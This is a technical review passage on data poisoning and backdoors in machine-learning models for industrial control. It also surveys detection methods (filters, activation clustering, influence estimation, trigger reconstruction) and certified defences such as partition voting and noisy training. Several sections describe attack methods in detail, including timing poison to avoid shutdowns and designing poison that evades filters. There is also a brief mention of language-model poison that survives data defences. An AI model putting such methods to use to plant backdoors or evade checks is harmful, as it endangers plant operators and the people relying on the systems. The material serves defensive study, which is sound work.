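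The milder attacks in the 2021 study are probably the main reason for the difference. The number of sensors doesn't explain it, because both studies gave the detector the same four channels for two attacks on the same water tank. The detector still resisted even weakened versions of these attacks in 2020 but accepted the re-created ones in 2021.

Tests on artificial waves support this explanation. In the 2021 study, the attacker could shift a reading by up to 0.9 if the false value stayed within the wave's normal range, but by at most 0.5 if it fell outside that range. The 0.5 limit came from the design of the network's last layer.

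The gradual attacks were the easiest to hide. Two of the SWaT attacks change a water level by 1 mm every second. At the default threshold, hiding them took only one or two false sequences, because the detector's error on these attacks was already small.

### Poisoning a plant that reacts

A controlled plant reacts to false sensor readings, and recorded data can't capture that reaction. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked a running simulation, the Tennessee Eastman process. It represents a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable controls, and researchers often use it to test control systems.

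In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow of liquid out of a separator. The controller partly closes a valve to compensate, and the level in the separator rises. After almost three hours the false readings stop, and the controller opens the valve because the true flow is much lower. Liquid rushes into the next vessel and overfills it, which triggers a safety shutdown.

To hide such an attack, the attacker must first feed in smaller versions of it. Each one disturbs the real process, so other sensors change too and may raise an alarm. A strong enough disturbance could also shut the plant down early. The researchers trained one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns. They injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below a threshold, typically 40%, and launched the final attack only when that chance was above 80%.

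Each of the four attacks worked after 4 to 11 false sequences. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks. For the fourth, it raised alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

But this took a lot of preparation. The researchers had free use of the simulator and collected roughly 500 to 20,000 cases per attack to test their shutdown predictors. An attacker without an accurate simulator would have to experiment on the real plant. The poison also left physical traces. In one set of trials, four false sequences within 63 hours made the plant more likely to shut down during weaker attacks.

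The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 settings tested against a convolutional network, another common type of model. It reduced that network's error about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack.

The researchers also tested three changes to the detector:

- **A lower alarm threshold** made poisoning harder. On SWaT, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
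- **Longer sequences** usually forced the attacker to use more poison, and reduced the detector's F1 score by only 2% to 4%.
- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths** worked better than either alone. In one test on artificial waves, the attacker needed 8 false sequences against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against both together.

### Does gradual change mean drift?

According to the NSA guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. The reason it gives is that attackers often want a quick and large effect.

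This reasoning doesn't apply to a detector that retrains on the readings it has accepted. An attacker has to change readings gradually to poison such a detector, because it flags abrupt changes and leaves them out of its training data. The SWaT attacks that changed a reading gradually were also the easiest to hide.

Abrupt changes often have innocent causes too. The guidance's example of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, happens all at once, and so does a recalibration. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (Iturbe, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) simulates the Tennessee Eastman plant losing one of its raw materials, either naturally or because an attacker closes the supply valve. In both cases, the measured flow dropped abruptly and looked almost the same, and the plant shut down after 17 hours and 43 minutes.

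The rule that slow changes are drift may still be right in most cases, since plants wear out far more often than anyone poisons their data. But if a plant has 200 slow shifts in a year and one is an attack, calling all of them drift is correct 199 times and misses the only attack. The rule could help decide what to investigate first, but it can't establish that a particular slow change is harmless.

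The guidance also recommends continuously monitoring accuracy. This would help against many kinds of poisoning, but the attacks by Kravchik and colleagues had to avoid raising false alarms on normal data. The detector gets worse only at recognising the planned attack, so accuracy measured during ordinary operation wouldn't reveal the change.

The speed of a poisoning attack depends partly on how often the plant retrains its model. In the 2021 experiments, each false sequence led to a new round of training. At one round a week, an attack that needs 39 sequences would take nine months, and at one round a month it would take more than three years. Kravchik and colleagues point out that ordinary drift may make the poison ineffective in the meantime and that an operator is more likely to notice a long attack. Frequent retraining helps a model keep up with drift but also shortens the time the attacker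 needs.

### Checks from outside the sensor

The outlet thermometer's readings alone can't show whether the oil is really getting warmer. Checking this requires information from another source, or at least a record of how the model behaved before the change began.

**A frozen reference model** is a copy of the detector saved when engineers trusted the data and never retrained. In the thermometer example, the frozen mean stays at 70 °C while the retrained one rises slowly towards 76 °C. Each hourly step is too small to notice, but the gap between the two models shows the total change. The plant could require an engineer to explain any gap above 2 °C before the next retraining.

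A frozen model will also flag real drift, and after a year or two it may flag almost everything, as the outdated detector did on SWaT. Comparing the retrained model with it shows how far the retrained model has moved, but not why. Engineers could also keep a fixed set of recorded or simulated attacks and check that each retrained detector still detects them. This would catch poisoning only if the planned attack resembled one in the set.

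**A second sensor** can show whether the process itself has changed, but only if it is independent of the first. If the first thermometer reads 76 °C and the second still reads 70 °C, at least one of them is wrong. Kravchik and colleagues warn that backup sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because they often share the same location, protection and supplier with the sensors they back up.

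Iturbe and colleagues compared the data at the controller with the data at the process. The two should be identical unless someone changes the signals in between. They built a statistical model from 30 normal runs of the simulated plant, then ran each of four situations ten times. They counted an event as an anomaly when three observations in a row exceeded the 99% limit.

| Situation | Data at the controller | Data at the process |
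|---|---|---|
| Natural loss of raw material | Flow is low | Same as at the controller |
| Attacker closes the valve | Flow is low | The valve command is abnormal |
| Attacker falsifies the flow reading as zero | Flow is low | Flow and valve opening are both high |
| Attacker blocks commands to the valve | No clear cause | No clear cause |

The comparison could separate the first three situations, which was not possible with the controller data alone. Blocked commands were harder to diagnose, as the method took almost an hour to detect them and did not identify the valve.

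These attacks were abrupt, and the experiment didn't involve retraining. The comparison should also work for slow changes to a signal on its way to the controller, but not if the attacker tampers with the sensor itself, because a heated or replaced thermometer sends the same false value to both places.

**Physical balances** can expose such a thermometer. In the heat exchanger, the heat that leaves the oil should equal the heat that enters the water, apart from small losses to the surroundings:

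$$F_o\,c_o\,(T_{o,\text{in}}-T_{o,\text{out}}) = F_w\,c_w\,(T_{w,\text{out}}-T_{w,\text{in}})$$

*F* is the mass flow, *c* is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, and *T* is the temperature. The subscripts *o* and *w* stand for oil and water. Suppose 2 kg of oil per second cools from 90 °C to 70 °C, with *c* = 2 kJ. The oil gives up 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 kW. Water flowing at 1 kg per second, with *c* = 4.2 kJ, absorbs this heat and warms by about 19 °C.

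If deposits raise the outlet temperature to 76 °C, the oil loses only 56 kW. The water also absorbs less heat and warms by about 13 °C, so the heat balance still holds. If someone falsifies the outlet reading as 76 °C, the oil appears to lose 56 kW while the water still absorbs 80 kW. This 24 kW gap appears however slowly the attacker changes the reading. But a false change of 0.5 °C creates only a 2 kW gap, which may be within the instruments' normal error.

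Balances are less useful for detecting slow changes in a stored quantity. In a tank with a cross-section of 5 m² and a flow of 480 m³ a day, lowering the level reading by 1 cm a day would make 0.05 m³ appear to be missing each day. Flow meters with an error of 0.5% could be wrong by 2.4 m³ a day, so they would never reveal the change. A second level gauge would reveal it once the two readings differed by a few centimetres.

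Maintenance records can explain a sudden step in a reading by showing that a sensor was recalibrated or the feedstock changed. Wear has no exact date, but engineers can check whether the reading recovers after a repair. If deposits caused the rise to 76 °C, cleaning the exchanger should bring the reading back to about 70 °C. If it stays at 76 °C, deposits were not the cause. Maintenance records can also be false, and an attacker who can read them could start the poisoning just after a recalibration, when engineers expect a change.

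Here is what each check would find if the outlet thermometer slowly rose to 76 °C.

| Check | Deposits in the exchanger | Faulty thermometer | Falsified thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Second thermometer | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees, unless also falsified |
| Heat balance | Holds | Fails | Fails, unless the attacker also falsifies other readings to match |
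| Cleaning the exchanger | Reading falls | No change | No change, unless the attacker imitates the fall |

The checks can distinguish real deposits from a wrong temperature reading, but they can't distinguish a faulty thermometer from falsified readings. A technician might find the cause by inspecting the instrument and its wiring. The detector shouldn't train on wrong readings whether the cause is a fault or an attack, so the plant can exclude them before anyone knows which it was.

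## How can poisoned training data be found?

Inspecting an instrument helps only while it is still installed. An owner who buys labels from a contractor, or trains on readings from five years ago, has to search the records for poisoned data. The method depends on whether the owner has only the data, also has a model trained on it, or has a small set of records known to be clean.

### Outlier filters

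When only the data is available, the simplest method is an outlier filter, which scores each record by how unusual it is and removes the highest-scoring ones (perhaps 5%) before training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters assume poison lies far from clean data. This assumption is reasonable because a false record that closely resembles true ones usually has little effect on a model.

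Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, mainly with linear classifiers. The filters remove records that are:

- far from the average of their class,
- far from that average along the line joining the two class averages,
- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data,
- outside the few directions in which most of the data varies, or
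- far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

These filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them, but attacks designed to pass them succeeded. Suppose healthy bearings run at 56 to 64 °C, and an attacker adds a record of 75 °C with the label "healthy". Its nearest neighbours are at least 11 degrees away, so the neighbour filter removes it. If the attacker adds six identical records instead, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the filter keeps them all. The class-average filter would still remove them, so the attacker lowers their temperature until it is just close enough to the class average to pass.

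With 3% poisoned training data, Koh and colleagues raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. They barely affected a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. The class-average filter limited the damage most, while the neighbour filter added almost no protection. Their attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. Exact copies of poisoned examples would also look odd in plant data, where dozens of noisy channels rarely repeat the same values, though an attacker could add a little noise to each copy.

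A later paper, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), helps explain why the results varied so much. It found that filters work mainly by shrinking the region where an attacker can place poison. With filters, the ones and sevens withstood even 10% poison.

Filters have the same weakness when a model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's demand. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested several defences, including TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps only the records with the smallest errors. In a small artificial example, false points close to the true ones tilted the fitted line. TRIM then removed several true points, kept every false one, and produced a worse line than no defence. On real data about loans, heart disease, house prices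 and appliances' energy use, most defences increased the error when the attacker prioritised stealth.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such attacks suit industrial equipment because many devices come from the same few suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities. An attacker can therefore alter many of them slightly with little extra effort. Their defence, BayesClean, uses the uncertainty of a Bayesian model's predictions to decide which records to reject. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned records. Unlike most of those defences, it doesn't require the owner to know what fraction of the data is poisoned.

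### Testing the maintenance flag

A record can be unremarkable by itself and still contribute to a suspicious pattern. The z-score measures how far the share of faults among records with some feature departs from the overall share:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of records with the feature, *p̂* is the share of faults among them, and *p* is the share of faults in the whole dataset. In the poisoned maintenance data, 60 of the 250 flagged records are faults. The overall rate is 550 in 10,050, so the expected number of faults is about 13.7, with a standard deviation of 3.6, which gives a z-score of about 12.9. Chance alone produces a score above 3 about once in 740 tests.

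The test also works on the version with 50 moved flags, where the score is about 16.

This is easy in the example because the flag is already the suspect. An owner who suspects nothing in particular has to search through pairs of conditions. If each of 200 sensors can be "high" or "low", there are 79,600 pairs of conditions on different sensors. Allowing 24 possible time lags between the two conditions makes 1.9 million combinations, and about 2,600 of them would score above 3 by chance. The flag's score of 12.9 would still stand out. But if the attacker had relabelled the ten flagged faults as healthy, the score would be only −3.2, which would be hard to distinguish from the chance results.

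Z-scores can also overstate the evidence from rare combinations. If a combination occurs in five records and all five are faults, its z-score is 9.3, which looks decisive. The exact probability of this happening by chance is about one in two million, so a search through 1.9 million such combinations would find about one.

Real causes of faults also score highly. Worn bearings vibrate, for example, so if 300 of 600 records with high vibration are faults, the z-score is about 48, far above the flag's. The test can only rank associations, so an engineer has to decide which ones make physical sense.

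Poison is easier to find in text, because a single word should seldom determine the label. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) computed a z-score for each pair of word and label, then removed the texts containing words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations from the mean score. They poisoned 20% of the training texts in four datasets. When the trigger was a few rare words or a fixed sentence, the test found nearly all the poisoned texts.

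A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to find. In the worst case, on news articles, a combined test of words and grammar found about 93% of the poisoned texts, but the rest were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 99.5% of the time. He and colleagues also warn that defenders may need new features to detect new kinds of trigger. In sensor data, a test that counts high and low readings would miss a brief ripple used as a trigger.

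Data filters may be unable to detect some poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every sample. They recommend auditing the trained model too.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

The owner of a model trained on suspect data can examine its activations, the values that its internal layers compute for each record. Activation clustering collects the activations of all the records with one label and splits them into two groups. A small, distinct group is suspicious because the model may be recognising those records by a trigger instead of by the usual features.

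Spectral signatures look for a direction in which the activations vary unusually. For each class, the method subtracts the average activation, finds the direction *v* of greatest variation, and gives each record the score

$$\tau_i = \left((h_i-\bar{h})\cdot v\right)^2$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the record's activation and *h̄* the class average. It then removes the records with the highest scores. Suppose a class has 95 clean records, whose activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned ones shifted by 10 in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to 5.75. The poisoned records score about 90 and the clean ones about 1. With a shift of only 1, the variance would be 1.05, and the method would probably pick some other direction.

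Both methods assume that the model represents poisoned data differently from clean data. This assumption can fail with frozen encoders, as earlier experiments showed, and when the poisoning rate is low. In experiments by He and colleagues, a spectral method missed 51% to 81% of poisoned texts, and activation clustering missed 0% to 100%. On a question-and-answer dataset, activation clustering missed 2.6% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 20%, but 99.3% at a rate of 1%. At the 1% rate, the z-score test missed 0.4% of the poison but also rejected about a fifth of the clean texts.

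### Checking labels without the poisoned model

A model trained on false labels adjusts its activations to fit them, which hides evidence of the poisoning. Dey and Islam (2026) measured this effect in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using a published attack that changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels and leaves every image untouched. In one case, the trained network classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

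One test compares each image's label with those of its 20 most similar images. Its score is the chance that it rates a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing. When dogs were the source class and cats the target class, the test scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's activations. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, and 0.995 on activations from the same network trained on clean labels. The test was the same each time, so the low score came from using the activations of a network that had learned the false labels.

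Their best method against an ordinary attack averages the DINOv2 features for each label, leaving out the least typical images. It flags an image if its features match another label's average better than the average for its own label. An owner needs only the data and a public encoder to use this method. The table shows how many clean images each method deletes to catch 90% of the false labels. SPECTRE is a more robust method related to spectral signatures.

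| Method | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Label averages on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never catches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never catches 90% |
| Removing images with high training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

After Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network, the trigger worked on only 0.2% of trucks but still worked on 24% of dogs. Even a clean network mistakes about 6% of the dogs for cats. SPECTRE reduced the rates less, to 1% for trucks and 51% for dogs, and deleted 10,000 images each time, while Dey and Islam deleted fewer than 3,000.

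A higher detection score didn't always produce a safer model. For dogs and cats, the published method Confident Learning scored 0.959 and the label averages scored 0.951. But after retraining, the trigger worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the label averages. The score covers the whole ranking, while only the top-ranked records are deleted.

An attacker who knows about the label averages can choose label flips that evade them. In that case, the averages found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of them. However, using the neighbour test instead did not clearly improve the retrained model.

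Dey and Islam caution that DINOv2 already represented images like these well, and that the method may fail in industrial inspection. The closest evidence for continuous signals comes from *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), which clusters features learned without labels from speech recordings. Its method outperformed the other defences it was compared with, and one refinement cut the share of clean recordings removed from 7.42% to 5.50%. A plant would need an encoder from a trusted supplier, trained on data from similar machines.

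### Influence estimation

Influence estimation starts from a suspicious prediction, such as a failure that the detector missed, and asks which training records caused it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, save copies of the model during training. At each saved stage *t*, they compare the gradient for a training record, *g<sub>i</sub>*, with the gradient for the suspicious prediction, *g*. Two examples with similar gradients push the model's parameters the same way. The influence of record *i* is proportional to

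$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \frac{g_i^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}}{\lVert g_i^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert g^{(t)}\rVert}$$

where *η<sub>t</sub>* is the size of the training step. Older estimators leave out the division by the gradients' lengths. Once a model has learned the poisoned records well, their gradients become very short, and those estimators rank them as unimportant.

The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Look for a group of records whose influence is far above the median.
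2. Remove them and retrain the model.
3. Repeat until the suspicious prediction changes.

The attack therefore always fails on the chosen prediction, so the method is best judged by how much clean data it removes. On recordings of spoken digits, where the trigger was a short burst of noise, the method removed 98.4% of the poisoned recordings and 0.07% of the clean ones. The trigger's success rate on all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%. On the hardest attack, against an image classifier, the method removed only 65% of the poisoned data, but that was enough to correct the prediction.

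When Hammoudeh and Lowd redesigned that image attack to evade the method, the measure of how well the method ranked the poison fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They say the method may fail if the attack uses very few records, if it uses so many (10%, for example) that they no longer stand out, or if its records have no more influence than clean ones. The method can also search for suspicious predictions by checking which have unusually influential training records. But if a trigger has never appeared in the plant's data, the owner has no suspicious prediction to examine.

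### A few trusted records

A small set of trusted records can show whether a pattern in the suspect data is real. Suppose the data shows a 24% fault rate for machines flagged as recently serviced. If engineers inspect 100 recently serviced machines and find about five faults, the 24% rate is false. If they find about 24, the association is real.

Other methods make this comparison automatically. DUTI looks for the training records that most affect the model's error on the trusted set, and DAN compares activations with those of clean examples. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the texts, DAN missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned texts in 11 of 12 tests and 81% in the other. When they poisoned 1% of the questions and answers, it missed 72% of the poisoned ones.

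Trigger reconstruction uses trusted records that don't contain the trigger. For each possible output *y*, it searches for the smallest change *δ* that makes the model give that output for most clean inputs:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term measures how far the model *f* is from giving the output *y*, and *λ* sets the penalty for large changes. If turning a signal into any of nine fault types takes a change of about 8, but turning it into "healthy" takes only 1, the model may have a backdoor. The owner can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean records, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model so that it stops responding to the trigger.

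The search assumes that the trigger is small and has the form the owner expects. A search for a small patch would probably miss the trigger in Dey and Islam's experiments, a faint wave that changed 951 of each image's 1,024 pixels. A model can also have weak points that no attacker planted. For example, lowering the vibration reading should make a bearing look healthier even to a clean model. If a detector has only two outputs, there are no others for comparison.

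*Pick your Poison* (2023) cites a study in which no defence applied after training could repair every backdoored model. However, the paper counts a defence as successful if it detects the backdoor or repairs the model. This standard is sensible for an owner who can throw the model away and return to an older one.

### Models without classes

Many of these methods come from image and text classification. A forecasting model or a controller outputs numbers, and its training records may have no class labels. The table shows how well each method suits such data. The last column is partly inferred, since most tests used classifiers.

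| Method | Needs class labels? | Use with continuous sensor values |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | No | Works directly, but misses false values in the normal range |
| Z-score test | Yes | Requires dividing readings into bands such as high and low |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Yes | Can read signals, but search within one class at a time |
| Label audit | Yes | Needs an encoder suited to the signals |
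| Influence estimation | No | Should work for any model trained with gradients |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually | The owner must guess which output the attacker wanted |

If the data has no class labels, its owner could use operating states such as start-up, full load and shutdown as the classes. The z-score test would then show whether a feature was too common in one state, but it would not detect a false pattern spread across all the states.

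### Records that look normal until they are in order

In reinforcement learning data, a false record can have an ordinary state, action and reward but not fit the records before and after it. Suppose a tank fills by 0.2 percentage points a minute when its valve is open, so the recorded levels are 60.0%, 60.2% and 60.4%. If someone changes the middle value to 40.0%, an outlier filter may miss it, because the tank is often at 40%. Comparing the value with its neighbours can reveal the change, because the level can't fall by 20 points in one minute and return in the next.

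A check for this predicts each state from the one before and measures the error:

$$e_t = s_{t+1} - \hat{f}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *f̂* is a model of the plant, preferably built from physical knowledge or trusted data. Small errors need to be added up over time to become detectable. A false rise of 0.02 points a minute is too small to distinguish from the sensor's noise, but it amounts to 2 points after 100 minutes.

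Rewards need a separate check. In the pump with the ripple trigger, each of the twenty false rewards was the reward for the other speed, so recalculating every reward from the recorded speed and power would expose them all. An attacker could avoid this by falsifying the readings to match the rewards, but then the sequence of states might look wrong.

These checks would also flag records of emergency stops and blocked valves, which are hard to predict. The attacks on robot data that altered the rarest or most surprising records chose similar records. Deleting every surprising record would therefore remove some of the poison, but also the examples a controller most needs for emergencies.

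The owner of a trained policy could adapt trigger reconstruction by using a simulator to search for a small change in the sensor readings that sharply lowers the total reward. The owner would also have to try the same change on a policy trained on other data for comparison.

### False alarms and rare faults

Even an accurate test flags mostly clean records when poisoning is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 records are poisoned, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 45 poisoned records and about 498 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged records are poisoned.

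The mistakes also affect some fault types more than others. Suppose a plant has 500 fault records, of which 480 show worn bearings and 20 show cavitation. A filter that removes the 5% of fault records furthest from the average fault will delete 25. If cavitation looks unlike bearing wear, those 25 could include all 20 cavitation records, and the model would then never learn to recognise cavitation.

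*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) notes that models memorise outliers and that removing them lowers accuracy. The drop in average accuracy may be too small to notice, as with the missed failures in pump 17.

Engineers can reduce the risk of losing genuine examples of rare faults by setting flagged records aside for review instead of deleting them. They can also keep a few confirmed examples of each rare fault out of the training data, then use them to test one model trained on the unfiltered data and another trained on the filtered data. If only the first model recognises cavitation, the filter has probably removed genuine examples of it.

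## Which training methods limit the harm of poison that is missed?

Filters and audits miss some poison, and the model's owner can't know how much is left. Some training methods allow for this by limiting what a small number of false records can do to the model. A few provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that poison up to a given size can't change a decision or can't lower performance below a given level.

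### Partition and vote

Suppose a company wants a model to decide whether to hold or raise a reactor's temperature setpoint. It divides its records into 50 separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. In one situation, 38 vote to hold and 12 vote to raise.

A false record in one part can influence only the model that trains on that part. At worst, it reverses that model's vote. Twelve false records in twelve different parts could change the result to 26 to 24, so the setpoint still holds. A thirteenth could produce a tie. In general, if the winning action has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, the decision survives *K* changed votes as long as

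$$n_1 - K > n_2 + K \quad\text{or}\quad K < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

The certificate holds whatever the false records contain, so a more skilful attacker gains nothing. It also applies when the data may already be poisoned. If the owner counts 38 votes to 12 on such data, and the poison affects no more than 12 parts, the clean data would have led to the same decision. That decision could still be bad, because the certificate only shows that the poison didn't cause it.

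If the company assigned records to parts in rotation, one inserted record would push all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. A common solution is a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each record's content into a number, which determines its part. Adding or deleting a record then affects only one part. But altering a record changes its number, which may move it to another part and so affect two. Twelve altered records could therefore change 24 votes and turn the result into 14 to 36, so the certificate covers 12 additions or deletions but only six alterations. Assigning records by something the attacker can't change, such as a protected serial number, would restore the limit of 12 for alterations.

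Even when all 50 models agree, their vote is only guaranteed to stay the same after up to 24 changes to the archive, however large it is. Using more models would raise this limit, but each would learn from less data. If a plant has 30 recordings of a rare fault, at least 20 of the 50 models will be trained on none of them.

### Certificates for recorded control data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to offline reinforcement learning. It hashes whole trajectories (recorded runs from start to finish) into 50 parts, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote at every step. For a single action, COPA can certify how much poison the vote can tolerate in that state. It can also certify a minimum total reward for the whole run.

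Votes are much closer in some states than in others, and an attacker may need to change only a few critical actions. In the video game Pong, for example, one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point. Wu and colleagues tried to protect critical actions by adding up the votes from the last few steps. This helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next. Voting on each step separately often worked better in Breakout and a driving simulation, where the best action changes more often. A slow process such as a furnace would probably behave more like Freeway.

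To find the minimum total reward, COPA works out which actions the attacker could make win the vote at each step, follows every resulting branch, and takes the lowest total. The calculation assumes that the run always starts in the same state and that an action always has the same result, which is true of few plants. The certificate for a single action needs only the votes, so an operator could compute it while the controller is running, even if the input contains a trigger.

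### Adding noise to the training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used differential privacy instead of separate parts. This technique was developed to stop a model from revealing whether its training data included a particular person. It limits how far any one record can move the model's parameters and adds random noise during training, so one false record can't do much harm.

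The method can certify a policy's expected total reward, *J*. If the total reward always lies between 0 and *b*, then

$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,\big(J(\text{clean}) - b\,\delta\big)$$

Here *ε* measures how much the poison can change the outcome of training. It rises with the number of poisoned records and falls as more noise is added during training. *δ* is a small allowance for unlikely cases. If *δ* is negligible and *ε* is 0.5, a policy that earns a reward of 100 after clean training still earns at least about 61 after poisoning. To guarantee that the reward falls by no more than half, *ε* must be no higher than about 0.69.

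Unlike COPA's, this reward bound covers environments with random outcomes and continuous actions, such as valve positions. But the owner has to estimate the clean reward by running the policies. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies and ran 500 trials for each estimate, which a plant could do only in a simulator.

They also certified single actions by taking a vote among the 50 policies. The table shows results for DQN, a standard algorithm, including the average number of poisoned runs an action could tolerate.

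| Training | Freeway: reward on clean data | Freeway: poisoned runs tolerated | Breakout: reward on clean data | Breakout: poisoned runs tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

COPA and medium noise both reduced the clean reward by about 15% to 18%. At that level of loss, the noise method tolerated almost six times as many poisoned runs as COPA on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout. With another algorithm, C51, high noise caused a much larger loss, reducing the Breakout reward from 389.3 to 102.7. On the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, the reward fell from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the noise.

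For Freeway, Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees the agent loses less than half its reward with 7.17% of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Their dataset has 976 runs, so 7.17% is 70 runs, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one run. The COPA figure must come from a larger dataset, so the percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods. COPA's reward bound also covered only 400 steps of a game that normally lasts 2,000. The table gives a fairer comparison.

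The loss of less than half is also measured against a policy trained with the same noise. If that policy earns 16.6 on Freeway, the guaranteed minimum is about 8.3, or 41% of what a policy trained without noise earns.

### One false sensor and fifty models

These certificates cover a limited number of altered records or runs, but an attacker in a plant may control a sensor and so alter every record that includes its readings. If a plant stores one record a minute, a thermometer that gives false readings for a week alters 10,080 records. Hashing each record spreads them over all 50 parts, with about 200 in each. Every vote could then change, and a certificate for 12 records would not cover the attack. The noise method has the same problem, since at medium noise on Freeway an action tolerated an average of 146 altered steps.

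Dividing the data differently might help. What follows is reasoning from the voting rule, not an experimental result.

Suppose the company splits five years of data by period, assigning each calendar week as a block to one of the 50 models at random. A false reading that lasts up to 11 weeks touches at most 12 calendar weeks, so it can change at most 12 votes. If each model instead gets one continuous block of about 36 days, a false reading can last up to 13 months and still change at most 12 votes. But each model is then trained on only one season, so the models will disagree more often and the votes will be closer. Neither arrangement protects against a thermometer that reads wrong for the whole five years.

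**Splitting models by sensor.** If five models each use a different group of instruments, false readings from a thermometer affect only the model that uses it, and the other four can outvote that model. This would also stop a trigger on one sensor from reaching the other models. However, a model that receives only flow readings can't detect a mismatch between the flow and the motor current. The separation is also incomplete in a controlled plant, because a false reading changes the controller's action, which changes the true readings elsewhere. If all five models learn from rewards calculated with the same power meter, false readings from that meter can affect them all.

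A company with nine plants could split its training data by site, train one model at each plant and take a majority vote of their predictions. If an attacker controlled the data at two plants, a 7 to 2 vote would survive because changing both votes could only reduce it to 5 to 4. The plants would have to be similar enough for their models to agree. They may also share suppliers, a cloud archive or a pre-trained encoder, through which poison could reach several plants. A poisoned shared encoder would affect all nine models, so the company would still need a secure transfer defence such as T-Core.

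Each certificate depends on the assumption that an attacker can't reach many parts at once. Engineers would have to check this assumption against the plant's wiring, accounts and suppliers.

### Learning from corrupted records

Corruption-robust learning trains one policy with calculations that a few bad records can't distort much. In the two-speed pump example, 50 inflated rewards lifted the mean reward for fast speed above that for normal speed. The median, or middle value, for fast speed stays at 0.80, so a learner that used medians would still choose normal speed, even without reward clipping.

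The median fails against the attack that changed all 2,000 rewards by about 0.1, because the typical record is then false. It can also hide real dangers. Suppose an action earns 1.00 in 98 runs out of 100 but damages the machine in the other two, for a reward of −50. The mean is −0.02, which correctly shows that the action is bad, while the median is 1.00. Without outside information, a robust average can't distinguish a rare disaster from a few false records.

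Wu and colleagues describe a robust version of least-squares value iteration that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. The method estimates action values by regression and has probabilistic guarantees for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for these problems, offline learning is harder to protect than online learning. Liu and colleagues object that such bounds measure the distance from an ideal policy that nobody can obtain in practice. An owner would learn from these bounds how the error grows but not how much reward is safe.

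A more practical proposal gives suspicious runs less weight. *dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) trains a classifier to tell a small trusted set of runs from the full dataset. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on runs that resemble the trusted ones. This method ignores rewards, so false rewards can't mislead it directly, but it also can't learn which recorded actions worked best. Genuine emergency stops would get little weight unless the trusted set contained some. The paper shows a simulated robot performing badly after poisoning, but it reports no measurements of how well the defence works.

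### Recovering a poisoned policy

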